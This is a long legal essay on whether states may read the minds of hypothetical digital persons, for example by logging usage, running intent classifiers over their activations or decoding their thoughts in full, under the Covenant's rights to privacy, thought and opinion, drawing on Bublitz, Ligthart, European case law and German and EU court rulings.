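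Mind-reading seems to be a reason to interpret Article 18 as forbidding more than threats. An interrogator may not threaten a prisoner with violence to find out whether she believes in God. If Article 18 forbade only the threat, the interrogator could put her in a scanner and read the answer. The article would then allow the most effective way of discovering what people believe. The government's best reply is that Article 18 protects the freedom to think rather than the secrecy of thoughts, and that a person whose mind is read in secret thinks as freely as before.

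But the authority can't keep its programme secret without violating Article 17, which requires a public law. All 10 million digital persons would therefore know that the authority examines their activations and flags some thoughts. Shaheed cites research suggesting that people change their behaviour when they know they are under surveillance, and reports a further claim that thorough surveillance can eventually change what they think. A digital novelist, for example, might give up thrillers about terrorists. Because a public programme would put pressure on thought itself, a court should accept the second premise, though it would have to go beyond the text of Article 18(2) and anything the Committee has decided.

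### What counts as a thought

The third premise depends on what "thought" means. Bublitz disagrees about this with Sjors Ligthart, a Dutch legal scholar and his co-author on the 2022 paper. Bublitz thinks the word covers a broad range of mental content as well as the activity of thinking. In *What is thought, or what should it be?* (2025), Ligthart defends what he calls the moderate view, that the right primarily covers thoughts with a major impact on how a person lives, such as political, philosophical and scientific convictions. On this view, the right would generally not cover a preference for tea over coffee.

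Ligthart's first argument comes from the drafting of the Universal Declaration. Early drafts of its Article 18 protected only religion and conscience, and the drafters added "thought" so that it would also cover philosophical, political and scientific views. Bublitz replies that these were examples and that there is no evidence the drafters meant them as a complete list. Ligthart more or less accepts this and now claims only that the records show the minimum that "thought" must include.

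His second argument relies on the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a similar article in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court has repeatedly said that the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion covers only views with "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Bublitz objects that the Court developed this test in cases about outward conduct, where strictness makes sense. Someone who manifests a belief may want an exemption from a rule that binds others, such as military service, while an unexpressed thought usually affects nobody. Ligthart answers that the European article, like Article 18 of the Covenant, gives people a right to manifest religion and belief but not thought, so the Court can only mean inner thought when it applies the test to freedom of thought.

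This is a good reply, but Ligthart admits that the Court has hardly explained the test and has never applied it in a case about inner thought. The Court also has no authority over the meaning of the Covenant. The UN Human Rights Committee says that Article 18 covers thought "on all matters", which seems to favour Bublitz. But the phrase is not decisive, because a thought on any subject might still have to be important enough to qualify for protection.

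The broad reading would have large effects beyond mind inspection. Ligthart and colleagues cite a warning that it could ban outright advertising and other ordinary ways of changing people's minds. Bublitz himself thinks the right can be read too broadly. He gives the example of a case in which the former European Commission of Human Rights treated a couple's wish to give their daughter a particular name as a protected thought. He and Ligthart agree that an absolute right must be limited in scope, and Bublitz would set the limit by how serious the interference is.

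### A plan, a memory and a political belief

Suppose a decoder reads a digital person's mind and finds a plan to release a virus, a memory of buying laboratory equipment, and a belief that the government deserves to fall.

| Found in the mind | Article 18 if "thought" means any mental content | Article 18 if "thought" means chiefly weighty convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to release a virus | Absolute protection | Probably no protection |
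| Memory of buying equipment | Absolute protection | Usually no protection |
| Belief that the government deserves to fall | Absolute protection | Absolute protection |

The broad reading protects the plan because an intention is a mental state like any other. Shaheed includes "unexecuted intentions" among the thoughts for which a state may never punish anyone. On Ligthart's reading, the plan is probably unprotected because it is a decision about what to do rather than a conviction. But he also cites a European judgment that an intention to vote for a particular party is a thought within the forum internum, so some intentions are protected. A digital person that planned its attack for a political cause might claim the same protection. Giving a fanatic's plan absolute protection and an extortionist's plan none would be absurd. A court that adopted Ligthart's reading could avoid this by protecting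 the conviction behind the attack but not the decision to carry it out.

If memories are thoughts, the broad reading makes compulsory testimony unlawful, because it says the state may never force anyone to reveal a thought. Yet states routinely oblige witnesses to say what they remember. Nasseri reports Bublitz's answer that testifying requires a witness to remember, but the duty to testify doesn't necessarily interfere directly with the inner domain of thought. On this view, a court could order the digital person to testify about the equipment, but the authority couldn't extract the same memory from the person's weights.

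This distinction has some merit, since a witness can stay silent and a mind under a decoder can't. But it fits badly with the Committee's general comment of 1993, which rules out compelling anyone to reveal their thoughts. Those words most clearly describe a witness who faces prison for staying silent, yet Bublitz would permit that disclosure. Bublitz would instead forbid the scan, which the words describe least well because a scan doesn't compel anyone.

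The question has already come up for human brains. Shaheed reports that an Indian court accepted a form of brain imaging as evidence that a murder defendant had lied about their memories, and later sentenced the defendant to life. He adds that the accuracy of such methods is heavily contested.

Both readings protect the political belief, and an inspector can't tell whether a mental state is a weighty conviction or a shopping list until the decoder has read it. The narrow reading therefore helps the government only if its program can find plans without also decoding convictions.

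### The separate protection of opinions

Article 19(1), the right to hold opinions without interference, would still apply even if courts read Article 18 as narrowly as Ligthart does. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), the Covenant permits "no exception or restriction" to this right, which covers all opinions, including political, scientific, historic, moral and religious ones. Although Article 4(2) doesn't list freedom of opinion among the rights that states can't suspend in an emergency, the Committee says that they can't suspend it either, because doing so could never become necessary. Nor can a state exempt itself from this right through a reservation, a statement made on joining a treaty that it doesn't accept a particular provision.

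The wording of Article 19(1) suits the digital persons better than that of Article 18(2), because a state can interfere with an opinion without coercing anyone. The government would answer that Article 19(1) protects only *holding* an opinion, and that a digital person still holds its opinion after a scan.

The lawyers would then turn to paragraph 10 of the same general comment, where the UN Human Rights Committee says that the freedom to express an opinion includes the freedom not to express it. This looks like a right to keep opinions secret, though perhaps not an absolute one. The paragraph is in the comment's section on freedom of opinion, which has no exceptions, but the sentence is about freedom of expression, which states may restrict. Ligthart and colleagues treat the freedom not to express an opinion as part of the qualified right. For opinions that somebody has never expressed,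 it is at least as plausible that the protection is absolute, since a state that reads them isn't restricting any expression.

Article 19(1) would protect the motive for an attack better than the plan. A belief that a city deserves to burn is an opinion, but an intention to burn it or a memory of buying petrol is not. A government that had defeated the claim under Article 18 could therefore still search for the intention, as long as it left the opinion alone.

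The article also restricts how the authority chooses its targets. The Committee says that no one's Covenant rights may be impaired because of their actual, perceived or supposed opinions. Privacy is a Covenant right, so the authority couldn't single out digital anarchists for scanning on the basis of their anarchism, even if the scan were otherwise lawful under Article 17.

### Logs, flags and readouts

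The absolute rule mostly doesn't cover ordinary usage records, because an official can only guess at thoughts from them. Shaheed lists surveillance that infers thoughts among the possible threats to freedom of thought, but he notes that predictive systems don't reveal "actual" thoughts. Collecting these records therefore falls mainly under Article 17.

This conclusion depends on what is in the logs. Shaheed describes a theory that diaries, notebooks and internet search histories can be part of a person's thinking, not just expressions of it. On that theory, a digital person's chain of thought and searches might have absolute protection. He points out that the theory would cause complications, including in the justice system, and that privacy law already gives such material qualified protection. Courts will probably be reluctant to adopt the theory, because it would also bar the police from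 reading any suspect's notebook.

The amount of detail in the logs also matters. A record of how much processing a digital person used each hour reveals little about its thoughts. But a digital mind runs as computation, so a log of every operation would be a complete recording of its thinking, even if nobody had decoded it yet. No natural point between these extremes separates a usage record from a record of thought. A legislature that wanted to stay clear of Article 18 would therefore have to set a limit well short of a complete log and forbid officials to collect more detailed records.

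The intent classifier is harder to judge. On the broad reading, it obtains a thought from each plotter it catches. For the nearly 9.99 million digital persons it clears, it reveals only that it detected no dangerous plan. The government might say that the absence of a thought isn't a thought, but if a state made every citizen declare truthfully, on pain of prison, whether they were planning treason, it would force them all to reveal something about their minds, even though nearly everyone would say no. The fact that the classifier extracts very little from each mind would help the government only if the court held that an interference must reach a minimum level of seriousness before the absolute right applies.

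On the narrow reading, the classifier could be lawful if it detects only plans, but this is hard to guarantee. If most of the plotters in its training examples hold extreme political views, it may learn to recognise the views instead of the plans. It would then detect convictions that Article 18 protects on either reading, and opinions that Article 19(1) protects. Engineers could test for this by checking whether it flags volunteers who hold the same views but have no plans more often than other volunteers. A statute should require that test, since the result could decide whether the scan is lawful.

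The state couldn't imprison anyone on the basis of a flag alone, even a lawful one. Shaheed says it is widely accepted that states must never punish people for mere thoughts, whether or not the authorities have identified those thoughts correctly. This rule protects the 19 real plotters as well as the roughly 10,000 digital persons whom the classifier flags by mistake. To prosecute, the state would need an act, such as an order for the DNA of a dangerous virus. Many states punish early preparation for terrorism, and Shaheed worries that some of these laws come close to punishing thought, such as those that make it a crime to look at online material that might be useful to a terrorist. The authority could more easily defend a precaution, such as asking DNA suppliers to double-check a flagged customer's orders, though if the precaution lasted for years it would start to look like a punishment.

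If the court accepts that silent reading is an interference, a full readout would violate Article 18 on either interpretation, because it is bound to include political or moral convictions. The authority could try to build a decoder that leaves these out of its report, but that would be a more limited kind of inspection, and the decoder would still have to process the convictions to remove them.

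Good evidence against a particular digital person makes it easier to justify reading its mind under Article 17, but makes no difference under Article 18. If a digital person has already ordered the DNA, the authority can seize the package, search the suspect's messages with a judge's approval, and arrest the suspect for what it has done. But the authority can't read the suspect's convictions or, on the broad reading of Article 18, search its mind for the names of accomplices.

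## Which right applies when both cover the same inspection

A full readout takes a digital person's thoughts, which are private information. Lawyers can therefore accurately describe it as an interference with privacy, as the government's will, or with thought, as the digital person's will. Whether the government's description helps its case depends on whether the court must choose one article or can apply both.

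### Applying both articles, or only one

If rights apply cumulatively, the court tests the inspection against every article that covers it, and the state has to pass every test. A government that proves its scan proportionate has shown only that Article 17, the right to privacy, doesn't forbid it. The scan could still violate freedom of thought. If rights apply exclusively, the court assigns each act to one article, usually the one that describes it most specifically, and ignores the rest.

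| The inspection | Both articles apply | Only Article 17 applies | Only Article 18 applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate, and leaves inner thought alone | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Proportionate, but interferes with inner thought | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Disproportionate, but leaves inner thought alone | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Disproportionate, and interferes with inner thought | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

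Calling the scan a privacy matter helps the government if only one of the two articles applies, because the outcome then depends on how the scan is classified. If both apply, the scan must still satisfy the absolute right to freedom of thought.

The third row shows a risk for the digital persons. If they persuade a court to judge the intent classifier under Article 18 alone, and the court decides that a yes/no flag doesn't reveal a thought, it won't examine the 10,000 false alarms, because those are a matter for the proportionality test under Article 17. Their lawyers should therefore argue that both articles apply.

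The Covenant fits the cumulative approach better. Each article has its own rule about limits, and nothing in Article 17 suggests that passing its test excuses a state from the others. The UN Human Rights Committee's definition of "unlawful" also supports this approach, because it requires any law that authorises an interference with privacy to comply with the Covenant. A statute that let officials violate Article 18 wouldn't comply, so a scan under it would be unlawful under Article 17 too. The Committee also bases its rule against compelling people to reveal their thoughts on Articles 17 and 18 together, which would be strange if only one article could apply to each act.

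If this is right, the government can't make an inspection lawful by classifying it as a privacy matter. It has to show that neither Article 18 nor the right to hold opinions in Article 19(1) covers the inspection. In their chapter on mental privacy, Ligthart and colleagues conclude that the privacy of opinions is, strictly speaking, absolute under the Covenant. They expect this to matter little for brain tests that predict reoffending, which hardly reveal opinions, but a full readout would reveal many.

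### How courts pick an article

Courts often decide a case under one article and say little about the others. They don't have to use the article that either side prefers. The European Court of Human Rights calls itself the master of how the law characterises the facts, meaning that the applicant supplies the facts and the judges decide which article covers them.

The Court set out the limits of this power in the Radomilja case, decided in 2018 by its Grand Chamber, the large panel that hears its most important cases. Several Croatians claimed to own plots of land because they and their predecessors had occupied them for generations. They expressly left the years from 1941 to 1991 out of their arguments to the Court, but a smaller panel counted those years anyway and found in their favour. The Grand Chamber disagreed, holding that judges may rely on an article nobody has mentioned, but not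 on facts outside the complaint. It also held that adding fifty years to a claim about long occupation changed the facts.

*Grosam v. the Czech Republic* (Herregodts, 2023) describes a later case in which the Grand Chamber again found that a panel had gone too far. The Court may choose the legal label, but it may not "substitute itself for the applicant and formulate new complaints".

These rulings don't bind the UN Human Rights Committee, but they suggest how lawyers for the digital persons should write a complaint. If a digital person complained only that the authority had kept its logs for too long, a court that followed this approach couldn't decide whether the classifier had read its thoughts. The complaint should say that the authority examined the digital person's activations, describe what the classifier was looking for, and state that the digital person had never expressed what the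 classifier found. The court could then apply Article 18 even if the complaint didn't cite it. However, the court could also decide the case entirely under Article 17, even if the lawyers had relied only on Article 18.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar case in *Wanner v. Germany* (2018). A German court had convicted Dieter Wanner of attacking a man in his flat, together with three unknown accomplices, over a debt of €3,500. Once the conviction was final, an investigating judge summoned Wanner as a witness against the accomplices and warned him that he could be detained if he didn't testify. He said he hadn't been present at the attack, and another court convicted him of giving false testimony.

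Wanner complained that the authorities had put unlawful pressure on him to confess to something he had always denied. He cited the European Convention's articles on ill-treatment, fair trial, freedom of expression and discrimination. The Court examined his complaint under freedom of expression, a qualified right. It said that even if this right covered his situation, his conviction was a proportionate way to prevent crime and maintain the authority of the judiciary, because testifying is a normal civic duty and he no longer risked prosecution for the attack.

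Ligthart and colleagues cite this decision as a sign that the Court treats a witness's duty to disclose memories as a matter of expression, which states may limit, rather than thought. It is weak evidence, because Wanner didn't rely on Article 9, the European Convention's counterpart to Article 18. He also complained about his punishment for lying, and the Court said that only a complaint about the coercion itself would require it to decide whether there is a right not to speak. Still, the Court could have raised Article 9 on its own initiative, and nothing in the decision suggests that the judges considered it.

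In *The right to freedom of thought under the European Convention*, Benziger (2024) found no European case in which freedom of thought was the main claim. When people raised it alongside other rights, judges usually relied on the other rights. In a 1986 Swedish case, atheist parents argued that religious instruction at school violated their child's freedom of thought, but the former European Commission of Human Rights discussed only freedom of religion. In a 1999 Spanish case, the applicants had been held against their will to "deprogramme" them of beliefs acquired in a sect. Although this was a direct attempt to change their beliefs, the Court found only that their detention violated the right to liberty and saw no need to separately examine Article 9, which protects freedom of thought.

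Pierre-Henri Teitgen, who proposed adding freedom of thought to the European Convention, wanted it to protect suspects from police methods that take away control of their minds. But Benziger notes that courts now handle even forced confessions under other articles, the ban on ill-treatment and the right to a fair trial.

A 2021 case offers some evidence on the other side. Czech parents objected to compulsory vaccination for non-religious reasons, and the Court remarked that their freedom of thought and conscience might be at stake. It rejected this part of the case, however, because they hadn't explained their objections well enough. Benziger thinks the Court may be becoming more willing to treat freedom of thought as a separate right. She also warns against reading too much into the older cases, since a court that prefers a more specific article hasn't decided that the general one has no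 content.

Shaheed found that the UN Human Rights Committee also tends to decide freedom-of-thought complaints under other rights. In Toonen's case, once the Committee had found a violation of privacy, it saw no need to decide whether Tasmania's laws also violated the Covenant's guarantee of equality. None of this shows how the Committee would handle a scan that was proportionate under Article 17 but arguably forbidden by Article 18.

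If a court finds the scan disproportionate under Article 17, it can leave the freedom of thought claim undecided with little immediate harm to the digital persons, because the scan has to end either way. The government can still come back with a narrower scan, since the court hasn't said whether any scan is allowed. But if the court upholds the scan under Article 17 and stops there, the digital persons lose without an answer to their main argument. A court should therefore leave the freedom of thought claim undecided only when it rules against the government.

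### A threshold borrowed from the law on ill-treatment

Courts that apply both articles still need a way to separate them. If "thought" means any mental content, every inspection that reveals a mental state could violate Article 18, even if it was proportionate. Several scholars therefore propose a severity threshold, a minimum gravity that an interference must reach before the absolute right applies and rules out any justification. Below that threshold, the state has to satisfy only the qualified rights.

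Ligthart and colleagues take their model from two articles of the European Convention. Article 8, the qualified right to respect for private life, covers a wide range of interferences with the body, such as taking a suspect's DNA, and allows states to justify them. Article 3 bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment absolutely, but it applies only to treatment that reaches a "minimum level of severity". To judge severity, the European Court looks at the treatment's physical and mental effects, how officials carried it out, the setting, the victim's age, sex and health, and the purpose and motive behind it.

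Ligthart points out that this threshold is relative although the right is absolute. Conditions that a healthy adult prisoner could tolerate might be inhuman for a sick child. But once a court has decided that the treatment meets the threshold, the state can't defend it by pointing to what it gained.

One weakness of the analogy is that ill-treatment usually hurts, while a digital person might not notice that the authority has read its mind. A court can ask how much a prisoner suffered, but a threshold for mind-reading needs some other measure of severity. Ligthart and colleagues acknowledge that bodily integrity and privacy are different kinds of interest.

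Ligthart reports that Bublitz would apply freedom of thought only to "interferences of some intensity or gravity". Bublitz would consider how important the thought is, but give special weight to the nature of the interference and the intrusiveness of the means. For mind-reading, his main condition is that it reveals thoughts the person hasn't made known through voluntary actions such as speech. He argues that brain imaging bypasses the person and extracts the thought, instead of pressuring them to disclose it, and he thinks this alone may be serious enough for freedom of thought to apply.

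### Control, secrecy, context and vulnerability

Ligthart and colleagues suggest four factors for such a threshold. They present the factors as ideas that need more work and don't say how to rank them.

Ligthart and colleagues begin with how much control an inspection method leaves the person. European judges have treated duties to take a religious oath in court, or to reveal one's religion on a tax form, as matters of outward religious practice, which states may limit. In those cases, people disclosed their beliefs through their own acts. At the other extreme, a hacker takes thoughts directly from a brain-computer interface, a device that links a brain to a machine, and the victim has no control over what the hacker learns. Ligthart and colleagues think absolute protection may be justified at least in cases like this.

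Another factor is the person's interest in keeping the particular thought secret, which is strong for political or religious ideas and weak for the memory of a sunset on holiday. Ligthart et al. place emotions, opinions about colleagues and memories of a crime in the large grey area in between.

The context matters because the same disclosure can have very different consequences. Someone whose homosexual feelings become known may face none in one country and prison or worse in another. Ligthart and colleagues also compare a gun licence applicant with a criminal defendant, both of whom must tell the state about their emotions and intentions. The applicant risks being refused a licence, while the defendant risks prison. Most legal systems would allow the state to question the applicant but would protect the defendant's silence.

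Finally, Ligthart and colleagues consider the person's vulnerability. European judges give extra protection to groups such as children, people with mental disabilities and prisoners. Ligthart and colleagues draw on the philosopher Robert Goodin, who argues that nobody should have exclusive, discretionary control over what another person needs to protect vital interests. They suggest that a state may commit an additional wrong when it takes unfair advantage of weakness. *Enslaving Minds* explores a similar idea for technologies that change thoughts, and asks how courts should distinguish forbidden exploitation of mental weaknesses from lawful influence.

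The European Court's list of factors for assessing ill-treatment also includes purpose, which Ligthart and colleagues deliberately leave out. If purpose counted, a court would have to ask whether the state's aim made the interference acceptable, which is the proportionality test. The authority would defend the inspection by saying that it was looking for weapons that could kill 100,000 people, and the absolute right would become a qualified one.

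Courts may not need to exclude purpose completely. They could let a bad purpose make an interference more serious without letting a good one make it less serious. For example, if an official read a digital person's mind to humiliate it, that purpose could count against the state, but the hope of saving lives would not count in the state's favor at this stage.

### Where the three kinds of inspection fall

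Human and digital minds differ most in how much control they have over an inspection. Brain-reading usually needs some cooperation, since the person has to perform a task, pay attention to pictures or sounds, or at least not sabotage the test. Ligthart and colleagues therefore doubt that even brain-reading without consent will regularly bypass a person's control completely. The authority can copy a digital person's activations or search its weights without any such cooperation, so the digital person can't resist by refusing a task or ignoring a picture.

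| Factor | Usage records | Intent classifier | Full readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over disclosure | Some, through the choice of programs and services | Almost none | Almost none |
| Interest in secrecy | Usually modest | Depends on what it detects | Very strong |
| Context | Depends on what follows | Depends on what follows | Depends on what follows |
| Vulnerability | High | High | High |

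Every digital person depends on hardware that somebody else can switch off, however the authority inspects that person, so vulnerability doesn't help separate the three kinds of inspection. Their vulnerability is still a reason to set the threshold low for all digital persons, or to limit the discretion Goodin objects to, for example by requiring a judge's approval before each readout.

If loss of control alone were enough, both the classifier and the full readout would cross the threshold. Each time the authority ran the classifier, it would violate an absolute right 10 million times, nearly always by learning that someone had no plan to build a weapon. This seems hard to accept, and neither proposal clearly requires it. Bublitz says only that bypassing the person may be enough, and Ligthart and colleagues would still consider what the inspector learned.

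One response is that the control factor identifies the worst cases for humans because they rarely lose control completely. Almost every inspection of a digital mind's internal states would involve such a loss, so the factor would do little to help a court decide which inspections were worse. But this is also a good argument for stricter protection. The limits of brain scanners usually protect a human's secrets, while a digital person has only the law. It would be perverse to give digital persons less protection because they are easier to read.

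I think we should treat loss of control as enough to bring an inspection close to the threshold, and then look at what the inspection reveals and what happens next.

 

A full readout would easily cross the threshold. It would expose political and religious convictions, which Ligthart and colleagues give as examples of thoughts that may deserve absolute protection, and the digital person couldn't withhold any of them. A judge's approval or strong evidence wouldn't change this.

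The classifier is the difficult case because the amount of information an inspection reveals is a poor measure of its severity. If the classifier wrongly flags one mind in a thousand, its average result carries only about a hundredth of a bit, whereas a page of ordinary text carries thousands. A program that reported only whether each person was gay would reveal just as little in this sense, but in some countries its answer could get people killed.

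What the classifier detects and what happens after a flag matter more. A classifier that detects only weapons plans, keeps nothing about the minds it clears, and leads at most to a second look at a customer's DNA orders would probably stay below the threshold. It would probably cross the threshold if it recognised extreme political views or if a flag led straight to arrest. The authority could also scan only those digital persons who apply for a licence to order DNA. This would resemble the gun licence, since a digital person could avoid the scan by not applying.

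Usage records would normally stay below the threshold, because a digital person has some choice about which programs it runs and whom it contacts. However, the source of the data shouldn't by itself decide which right applies. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) argues that a neural origin is relevant to how much protection data gets but doesn't automatically justify the highest level. A rule that covers only one kind of source is clear, but inspectors can avoid it by using another source. If the authority could work out a digital person's religion from its logs as reliably as from its activations, the interest in secrecy would be just as strong, even though the digital person had more control over the logs.

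A written chain of thought is harder to classify. The digital person writes the text, which suggests control. But if the person can't solve hard problems without writing, the text isn't a voluntary disclosure in Bublitz's sense. A court could reasonably treat the text more like thought when the digital person uses it only to work something out, and more like speech when the person sends it to somebody else.

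### Whether the threshold lets balancing back in

The main objection to a flexible threshold is that judges will use it to do the balancing that the absolute right forbids. A judge who knows that a scan could prevent 19,000 deaths has a strong motive to find that it isn't severe enough to meet the threshold. The result would be the same as balancing, though the judge would never mention proportionality. Ligthart and colleagues themselves quote the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee as saying that people tend to become consequentialists when the numbers are large enough.

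Ligthart and colleagues exclude the state's purpose from their factors but include context, and the two are difficult to separate. In their gun licence example, the questions seem acceptable partly because the applicant has less to lose than the defendant, but also because the state has a good reason to ask people who want guns whether they intend to shoot anyone. A government could reintroduce its purpose by describing its scan as taking place in "the context of preventing mass killing". The interest in secrecy has a similar problem, because a judge might say that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding a plan for mass murder.

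Supporters of a threshold can answer that it measures only what the inspection does to the person, while proportionality compares this with what the state gains, so the two tests give different results when the danger changes. Suppose the authority uses the same kind of classifier, with the same error rates and the same consequences for those it flags, to look for plans to evade tax. This scan would almost certainly fail under Article 17 even if the scan for weapons passed. Both scans would get the same result under a threshold based only on severity, because they intrude on the digital persons equally.

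Courts can use this comparison to check their reasoning. A judge could decide whether an inspection crosses the threshold before hearing any evidence about the danger, or at least explain the decision without mentioning the danger. If the explanation depends on the 19,000 deaths, the judge has been balancing the right against the danger.

The check won't remove all discretion, since judges will still disagree about how much weight to give control or secrecy. It also leaves officials and digital persons unsure where the line is until a court draws it, and certainty is one of the main advantages of an absolute rule. European judges have faced the same uncertainty over ill-treatment and kept the absolute ban, which suggests the uncertainty is tolerable. But they have had many ill-treatment cases to help them work out what counts as severe, and almost none about inner thought.

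A court that wants to take the danger into account could instead openly recognize an exception to freedom of thought. *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* argues that the right isn't completely absolute in existing law and shouldn't be. That position is harder to reconcile with the text of Article 18, but the government would at least have to defend that exception in public, rather than persuade a judge that reading a mind is a minor matter.

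## Absolute cores and limited exceptions

An open exception would make freedom of thought more like the right to privacy. Courts can reach a similar result under the right to privacy by holding that one part of it can never be balanced against other interests. In both cases, the authority could inspect some of a digital mind's contents but never the rest.

Article 17 of the Covenant doesn't mention an absolute core, although OHCHR says that limits on privacy must not destroy the essence of the right. German judges and the EU's highest court have gone further and decided what the core contains. Their rulings don't bind the UN Human Rights Committee, but they show how the idea works in practice.

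### A murderer's diary

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes human dignity inviolable and protects the essence of every basic right. The Federal Constitutional Court has concluded that everyone has a core of private life that the state may not enter for any purpose. Its *Order of the Second Senate of 14 September 1989* (1989) shows how hard it is to say what belongs in that core.

A court in Dortmund had convicted a man of murdering a woman in August 1985. He denied it, and the evidence was circumstantial. Investigators had found notes in his room at his parents' house. He said he had written them on a psychologist's advice, and in them he described his failure to find a girlfriend, his rage when he saw couples, and half an hour in which he fought the urge to commit a sex crime. The trial court used three of the notes as evidence of his personality.

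The constitutional judges agreed that even weighty public interests can't justify intruding on the core. They also agreed that a diary isn't automatically part of the core, because notes about planning a crime, for example, fall outside it. But these notes described impulses rather than a plan, and the eight judges split four to four. Under the court's rules, it can't find a violation on a tied vote, so the man lost.

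The four judges who prevailed thought that by writing his thoughts down, the defendant had released them from the inner domain he alone controlled. They relied more heavily on the content of the notes, which helped explain the killing and suggested that he was dangerous. Having placed the notes outside the core, they weighed his privacy against the interest in prosecuting a murder and decided that prosecution mattered more.

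The other four judges replied that a conversation with oneself stays private when one writes it down. The man had written the notes eight and seventeen months before the murder, and they contained nothing about it. The connection between the notes and the murder arose only afterwards, so he could neither foresee nor control it. The four also pointed out that almost any insight into a suspect's mind might bear on guilt. If that were enough to remove a thought from the core, anyone under suspicion would lose the core's protection.

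For a digital person, the argument about writing would matter most for the chain of thought, which resembles the man's notes. The argument doesn't apply to the digital person's activations, because merely thinking releases nothing. The argument from content would apply to both.

### Private homes and criminal plans

In 1998 Germany amended the Basic Law to let police bug private homes when investigating particularly serious crimes. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) upheld the amendment but found the statute implementing it partly unconstitutional. The court acknowledged that some people will always consider some crimes grave enough to outweigh a suspect's dignity, but held that the state may never weigh one against the other.

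Police must presume that a conversation at home with a spouse, close relative or similarly trusted person belongs to the core, unless they have specific indications that it will concern a crime. If they unexpectedly hear something that belongs to the core, they must stop listening, delete the recording and not use it, even as a lead. If they do not delete the recording immediately, an independent body must decide what they may use.

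A passage on motive in the 2004 judgment also fits badly with the result in the diary case. Under it, statements that reveal only feelings and don't point to a specific criminal act don't lose the core's protection merely because they might explain why somebody committed a crime. The four judges whose view did not prevail in 1989 reasoned similarly.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2016), ruling on the federal police's counter-terrorism powers, confirmed that discussing and planning crimes falls outside the core, even when the conversation also touches on highly personal matters. Confessions and confidential talks with a psychotherapist or defence lawyer stay within it despite some link to crime, because they encourage people to admit wrongdoing or prepare for its consequences.

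The German core would therefore do little to protect a digital person with a weapons plan. That person could still argue that the rulings concern plans people discussed or wrote down, and that none of them decides whether an unexpressed plan is also outside the core.

The core would protect a digital person's grief, sexuality and fear of its own impulses. It would less clearly protect the belief that the government deserves to fall, since a political opinion needn't be highly personal. The definition of thought that Ligthart defends plainly covers political convictions but perhaps not grief, so a digital person would want both kinds of protection.

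### Metadata and content in EU law

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lets states limit privacy only if they respect its essence, among other conditions. In its Digital Rights Ireland judgment of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice considered a directive that made telephone and internet companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The judges called this a particularly serious interference with privacy, but thought it left the essence intact because the directive didn't let the authorities learn the content of communications. They struck the directive down as disproportionate.

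Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, objected to Facebook sending his data from Ireland to the United States, where intelligence agencies might obtain it. In its 2015 Schrems judgment, the Court of Justice held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. Such a law fails regardless of its benefits.

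The German core depends on how intimate the information is, while under the EU judgments the essence depends on what kind of data the authorities get and how widely they collect it. A full readout of all 10 million digital persons would be general access to content, so no number of lives saved could justify it. A readout of one suspect wouldn't be general, and Schrems alone wouldn't rule it out, though in Germany it might still expose the core. Usage records would count as metadata and so fall outside the essence, but that wouldn't make collecting them lawful, since the directive was struck down even though it covered only metadata.

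It is harder to say whether the intent classifier violates the core of the right to privacy. The 2014 judgment depended on whether authorities could learn the content, and a yes/no flag reveals very little of it. But the 2015 judgment was about access, and the program has access to everything it scans. Neither judgment decides whether access by a program counts when no official sees the content.

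### Ligthart's implied limitations

In *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought*, Ligthart proposes a few implied limitations on the right, meaning limits that judges could read into the legal text although it doesn't state them. None of them may impair the right's essence. Rollnert-Liern (2026) sets out the argument in detail in *Reconfigurando la libertad de pensamiento ante el impacto de las neurotecnologías*.

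The European Court of Human Rights has held that a right can have implied limits if the treaty recognises it without expressly stating or defining it. The European Convention guarantees freedom of thought in general terms, without spelling out the freedoms from forced disclosure, punishment and impermissible alteration of thoughts. Ligthart therefore concludes that these freedoms can have implied limits too. He adds that the Court avoids interpreting unconditional rights so strictly that the results become absurd, as in its reading of the right to equal treatment.

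He would allow no implied limits on the freedom from punishment. The state could perhaps alter someone's thoughts without consent if this were necessary and proportionate, either to restore the freedom of thought of a person unable to consent or to prevent serious and imminent harm. More tentatively, he suggests that it could also obtain someone's thoughts to prevent serious and imminent harm to others, such as in a life-threatening emergency. Judges would decide whether an interference damages the essence of the right by asking how closely it bears on the values behind the European Convention, including democracy, pluralism, autonomy and dignity.

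Rollnert-Liern discusses a 2018 judgment against Lithuania that gives this view some support. A psychiatric hospital had detained a woman by force and given her antipsychotic drugs, and its psychiatrists had pressed her to change her attitude to meditation and to her own mental state. The European Court found a violation because Lithuanian law didn't provide for the interference. The Court would have had little reason to check this if no law could ever have permitted the interference. The judges also accepted that psychiatrists may try to correct a patient's beliefs when there is a clear and imminent risk that the patient will act on them dangerously.

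Ligthart's exception for disclosure would be of limited help to the authority, because a scan of all 10 million digital persons looks for plans at every stage, and most of them are not imminent. The exception could matter if investigators had arrested a digital person and learned that its accomplice would release a virus in four hours. If the suspect refused to name the accomplice, the exception could let the authority search the suspect's mind for the name, which the broad reading of Article 18 would otherwise forbid. The authority would have to search only for the name, because exposing the suspect's political convictions would probably damage the essence of the right.

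This argument is harder to make under the Covenant than in Europe because the UN Human Rights Committee has expressly ruled out limits on freedom of thought and exceptions to freedom of opinion. That leaves little room for implied limits or exceptions.

Ligthart has also come to doubt whether disclosure needs an implied limitation. According to Rollnert-Liern, his later view is that the privacy of thoughts may come from the ordinary right to privacy, which already has express limits. If so, a digital person might have only a qualified right against mind-reading.

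### A presumption instead of a ban

Rollnert-Liern, a legal scholar at the University of Valencia, compares Ligthart's approach with the severity thresholds that Bublitz and others propose. He finds that both allow some interference with minds without consent and depend on the circumstances of each case. Bublitz, for instance, would let psychiatrists treat some people against their will to restore their ability to think rationally, even when the treatment seems to exceed his threshold. Rollnert-Liern objects that such exceptions make a threshold much less useful for separating permitted from forbidden interference.

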